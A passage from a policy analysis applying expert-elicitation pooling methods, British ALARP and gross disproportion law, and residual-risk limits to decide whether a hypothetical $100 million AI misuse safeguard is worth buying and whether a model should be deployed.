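The choice of method can determine whether the safeguard appears worth its cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and the constructed panel's safeguard costs $100 million a year. The expected annual benefit is the mean reduction in annual risk multiplied by the loss, so the safeguard pays for itself if that mean reduction is at least 0.1 percentage points.

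| Method or expert | Expected annual benefit | Three times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | $172 million | $517 million |
| Quantile averaging | $172 million | $517 million |
| Median of percentiles | $77 million | $232 million |
| Performance weights | $55 million | $165 million |
| Logarithmic pool | $44 million | $131 million |
| Expert A alone | $2.4 million | $7 million |
| Expert B alone | $21 million | $64 million |
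| Expert C alone | $133 million | $400 million |
| Expert D alone | $533 million | $1.6 billion |

The performance weights here are illustrative. They give 0.7 to B and 0.3 to C, as if A and D had done too badly on the seed questions to get any weight.

In a simple comparison of cost and benefit, the safeguard is worth buying only under the linear pool and quantile averaging, and in both cases only because D is included. Without D, the average benefit would be $52 million.

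### Gross disproportion in British law

British safety law requires more than simply weighing a measure's burdens against its benefits. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which practitioners call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act in most workplaces, traces the usual interpretation to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Under this interpretation, an employer may decline a practicable measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

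A safeguard can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth in a conventional cost-benefit analysis. The journal article *ALARP* aims to resolve this conflict between the two approaches.

The courts have never said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE's inspectors start from rules of thumb that it gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in 1987. For risks to workers, an employer can decline a measure only if it costs more than three times its benefit. For risks to the public, this multiple, called the disproportion factor, is 2 if the risk is low and 10 if it is high.

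With a factor of 3, every pooled result in the table justifies the $100 million safeguard, while experts A and B alone still do not. This agreement between the methods depends on the chosen factor and the performance weights. An AI catastrophe would mainly harm the public, so the factor of 3 for workers is only a convenient middle value. With a factor of 2, the logarithmic pool supports spending no more than $87 million. With a factor of 10, every estimate except A's justifies the purchase. If A had done best on the seed questions, followed by B, C and D, the weights calculated earlier would put the benefit at $19 million, and three times that is still less than $100 million.

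Because the factor rises with the risk, the choice of pool can affect the decision twice. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), written by an independent group for the UK government, describes how the nuclear industry applies the test. A plant at the upper safety level, above which the regulator considers a risk unacceptable, can avoid a measure only if it costs ten times its benefit. At the lower level, where the risk is broadly acceptable, the factor is 1. Suppose one analyst uses the linear pool, calls the AI risk high and applies a factor of 10, while another uses the logarithmic pool, calls it low and applies a factor of 2. The first could justify spending $1.7 billion a year and the second $87 million, so the fourfold difference between the pools becomes twentyfold.

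The meaning of "high" isn't obvious for a rare catastrophe. If the $100 billion loss were all deaths, valued at $8.75 million each as in Righetti's report, the catastrophe would kill about 11,400 people. In a population of 100 million, each person's annual chance of dying this way would be 0.85 in a million under the linear pool's mean baseline risk. The Taskforce cites one in a million as the broadly acceptable level for a member of the public, so individual risk alone would suggest a low factor. HSE also expects employers to consider the extent and severity of a major accident, which points towards a higher factor.

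### What counts as a cost

The $100 million can include more than the developer's spending on the safeguard. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, guidance for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lets a nuclear operator count lost profit, such as income lost during a shutdown. The operator may count only the extra loss the measure causes, and whether it can afford the measure is irrelevant. By analogy, an AI developer could include the revenue it loses when a classifier blocks legitimate requests, but not the inconvenience to its customers, because the operator may count only its own costs.

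Many safeguards cost most in the first year. HSE would spread such costs over an appraisal period and discount later years, at 3.5% a year for costs and effectively 1.5% for health and safety benefits. Over ten years, the difference in rates raises the discounted value of a constant annual benefit by about 9% relative to that of a constant annual cost, which is small compared with the differences between the pools.

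HSE expects a sensitivity analysis, especially from an employer who uses cost-benefit analysis to argue that further measures are not reasonably practicable. For a catastrophe estimate, that analysis should vary the pooling rule. A developer who declined the safeguard because of a result from the logarithmic pool and a factor of 2 would then have to admit that the linear pool gives the opposite answer.

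A cost-benefit analysis also cannot be the whole argument, and HSE does not let employers use one to undermine established good practice. If running a misuse classifier became established good practice for models of a certain capability, a developer could not drop its classifier just because one pooling method put the benefit below the cost. The calculation matters more where there is no such practice, as with many new AI safeguards.

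### A test under revision

The gross disproportion test may be changed or dropped. In a 2011 Supreme Court judgment, Lord Mance called it "an unjustified gloss" on the statutory wording at issue in that case, and the Taskforce reports disagreement over whether this remark is binding. The Taskforce recommends asking instead whether a measure is proportionate, given the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm and the cost. Nail (2025) acknowledges in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the recommended wording is substantively identical to a proposal from Burges Salmon, the law firm that published the article.

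In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. The paper states the test backwards, as whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost. On the wider reforms, Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations by the end of September.

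If "proportionate" came to mean that a measure must cost no more than its benefit, the five pooling methods would again give different results for the constructed panel on whether the $100 million safeguard qualifies.

### Proposals for frontier AI

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that frontier AI developers usually rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of model performance that trigger specific safeguards. Many also consider marginal risk, the difference between a model's risk and that of a chosen comparison. A developer whose model is exactly as dangerous as a rival's could report a marginal risk of zero, even if the mean residual risk were 0.57% a year. The paper warns that total risk can rise unnoticed if every developer measures marginal risk against a shifting comparison.

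Several publications have proposed or discussed applying reasonable practicability to AI. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommended it for the Act's "high-risk" systems, in place of the European Commission's draft duty to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a two-tier arrangement that many industries use. Risk above an upper threshold is unacceptable, and if the risk falls between the upper and lower thresholds, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

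*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, applies the principle to existential catastrophe, whose severity can appear infinite. Under the principle, a developer might deploy a system despite some remaining risk if the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability has an infinite expected benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to that. Someone still has to put a finite value on the loss or set a limit on the probability.

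American negligence law offers a simpler comparison. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which proposes a duty of care for frontier AI developers, cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court compared the receiver's cost with the value of the lost cargo and found the owner at fault. On the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse lacking a cheap and effective safeguard by pointing out that its competitors lacked it too.

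### A limit on residual risk

A safeguard can be worth buying and still leave too much risk. Under ONR's approach, a risk can remain unacceptable even after the operator has taken every reasonably practicable measure, and a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. The Taskforce explains that the regulator considers shutting down a nuclear plant that exceeds one of the upper safety levels.

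Suppose the AI regulator allows deployment only if the chance that the annual residual risk exceeds 1% is at most 5%. The table gives that chance before and after adding the safeguard.

| Method | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Meets the limit with the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 14% | 11% | No |
| Quantile averaging | 18% | 13% | No |
| Median of percentiles | 1.9% | 0.5% | Yes |
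| Performance weights | 1.5% | 0.5% | Yes |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.7% | 0.04% | Yes |

The safeguard does not change the outcome under any of these methods. Under the linear pool, it passes the cost test, but the model exceeds the risk limit with or without it. If the regulator then stops deployment, the safeguard prevents no harm. The developer should buy it only as part of a package that brings the risk under the limit. The pooled risk would meet the limit only if D thought the package was about 72% effective, compared with 20% for this safeguard alone.

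If the regulator instead required only that the mean risk stay below 1% a year, the safeguard would pass under both the linear pool and quantile averaging, because both give a mean residual risk of 0.57%. D's 44% chance of exceeding the limit is decisive because the regulator requires 95% confidence.

The limit can also stop a deployment that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose stopping deployment would remove the whole baseline risk. Under the linear pool, the model with its safeguard carries an expected loss of $568 million a year, and the safeguard costs another $100 million. Deployment has a positive expected value if the model's benefits to society are worth more than $668 million a year, but it still breaches the limit.

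Regulators have to decide whether such benefits count. ONR does not believe it can weigh national factors such as "keeping the lights on". The Taskforce's proportionality test would include whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity, and the UK government plans to let the nuclear regulator consider national security, climate and economic growth. An AI regulator with similar powers could count a model's value to medicine or cyber defence, for example. It would still need to decide whether those benefits could ever outweigh a breach of the limit.

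### An expert who fears the model and doubts the safeguard

D's low estimate of the safeguard's effectiveness affects the purchase decision and the deployment decision in opposite ways. The next table varies only that estimate and uses the linear pool throughout.

| Panel | Expected annual benefit | Chance that residual risk exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C only | $52 million | 0.5% |
| With D, who thinks the safeguard is 80% effective | $572 million | 3.5% |
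| With D, who thinks it is 20% effective | $172 million | 11% |
| With D, who thinks it is useless | $39 million | 13% |

If D thinks the safeguard is useless, adding D to the panel lowers the expected benefit from $52 million to $39 million. It also raises the chance of exceeding the limit from 0.5% to 13%. D's view therefore weakens the case for buying the safeguard and strengthens the case for stopping deployment.

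This lets a developer use the same expert selectively. To avoid the expense, it could quote D's opinion that the safeguard doesn't work, then dismiss D's estimate of the baseline risk as alarmist. But both estimates may come from the same belief, for instance that very capable attackers will evade any classifier. If the developer accepts that belief as a reason not to buy the safeguard, it has to explain why the belief is irrelevant to deployment.

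A low estimated benefit is ambiguous for the same reason. A's $2.4 million means there is hardly any risk to remove, whereas a benefit of zero from D would mean a large risk remains and the developer needs a different safeguard. Reporting the residual risk beside the benefit distinguishes the two cases.

### The value of learning which expert is right

The developer could pay for research into the disagreement before paying for the safeguard. Suppose it considers each expert equally likely to be right and compares costs and benefits without a disproportion factor. With no further information, it would buy the safeguard, for an expected net gain of $72 million a year.

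If it knew which expert was right, it would decline under A or B and buy under C, for a net gain of $33 million, or D, for $433 million. The average net gain over the four cases is $116 million, so knowing which expert is right is worth about $44 million a year. All of this value comes from not buying the safeguard under A or B, which saves $98 million if A is right and $79 million if B is. The $44 million figure matches the benefit under the logarithmic pool only by coincidence.

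A disproportion factor of 3 leaves the saving at $44 million, because the developer would still decline only under A or B. With a factor of 10, it would decline only under A, and the saving would fall to $24 million.

The research only has to show whether the truth is closer to the views of A and B or to those of C and D, not which expert is right. But it has to be reliable. A study that identified the correct pair 80% of the time would be worth only $12 million a year. One that was right less than about 73% of the time would be worth nothing, because the developer would buy the safeguard whatever the study found.

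Knowing which expert is right would still leave some uncertainty about the risk. If D is right, for example, there is a 31% chance that the true annual benefit is below $100 million. Knowing the true risk would be worth about $60 million a year, and settling the dispute between the experts would provide almost three quarters of that.

The value of information also depends on the weights. With 0.7 on B and 0.3 on C, the developer would initially decline the safeguard, and learning which of the two was right would be worth $10 million a year. A method that gives A and D no weight therefore reduces the apparent value of research into whether either is right.

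The developer with equal credence in each expert should buy the safeguard while the research is under way if it can cancel the purchase later. Waiting a year for the results would give up an expected $72 million. These figures cover only the purchase. Research could be worth much more if it also showed whether the model was safe to deploy, but calculating that value would require an estimate of the model's benefits.

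### Where the choice of method stops mattering

Let $m$ be the mean risk removed, $L$ the loss, $K$ the annual cost of the safeguard and $k$ the disproportion factor. The safeguard passes the cost test if

$$k\,m\,L \ge K$$

Whether the safeguard appears worth its cost therefore depends on the ratio of its annual cost to the loss. With a factor of 1, it appears worth buying under all five methods if this ratio is below 0.044%, and under none if it is above 0.172%. For a $100 billion loss, the methods disagree only if the annual cost is between $44 million and $172 million. A factor of 3 raises this range to $131 million to $517 million.

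The table keeps the cost at $100 million and varies the loss.

| Loss per catastrophe | Methods that support buying, factor 1 | Methods that support buying, factor 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | None | None |
| $50 billion | None | Linear pool, quantile averaging, median of percentiles |
| $100 billion | Linear pool, quantile averaging | All five |
| $200 billion | All except the logarithmic pool | All five |
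| $250 billion | All five | All five |

An analyst who is sure that the loss would be at least $250 billion therefore doesn't need to choose a pooling method before deciding on this purchase. The separate experts would all support the purchase only if the loss were much larger. With a factor of 1, A would support buying the safeguard only if a catastrophe would cost more than about $4.2 trillion.

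Information about the experts is worth most when the choice of whether to buy the safeguard is closest. With a loss of $100 billion and equal credence in each expert, the information's value peaks at about $90 million a year, when the safeguard costs $172 million. The value is zero if the safeguard costs less than $2.4 million, because every expert would buy it, or more than $533 million, because none would.

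At 95% confidence, the safeguard meets a residual-risk limit above 2.6% a year under all five methods and a limit below 0.09% under none. The methods disagree about limits between these values. This test does not depend on the size of the loss. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, all four experts would support buying the $100 million safeguard, but the linear pool would still give an 11% chance that the residual risk exceeds 1% a year.
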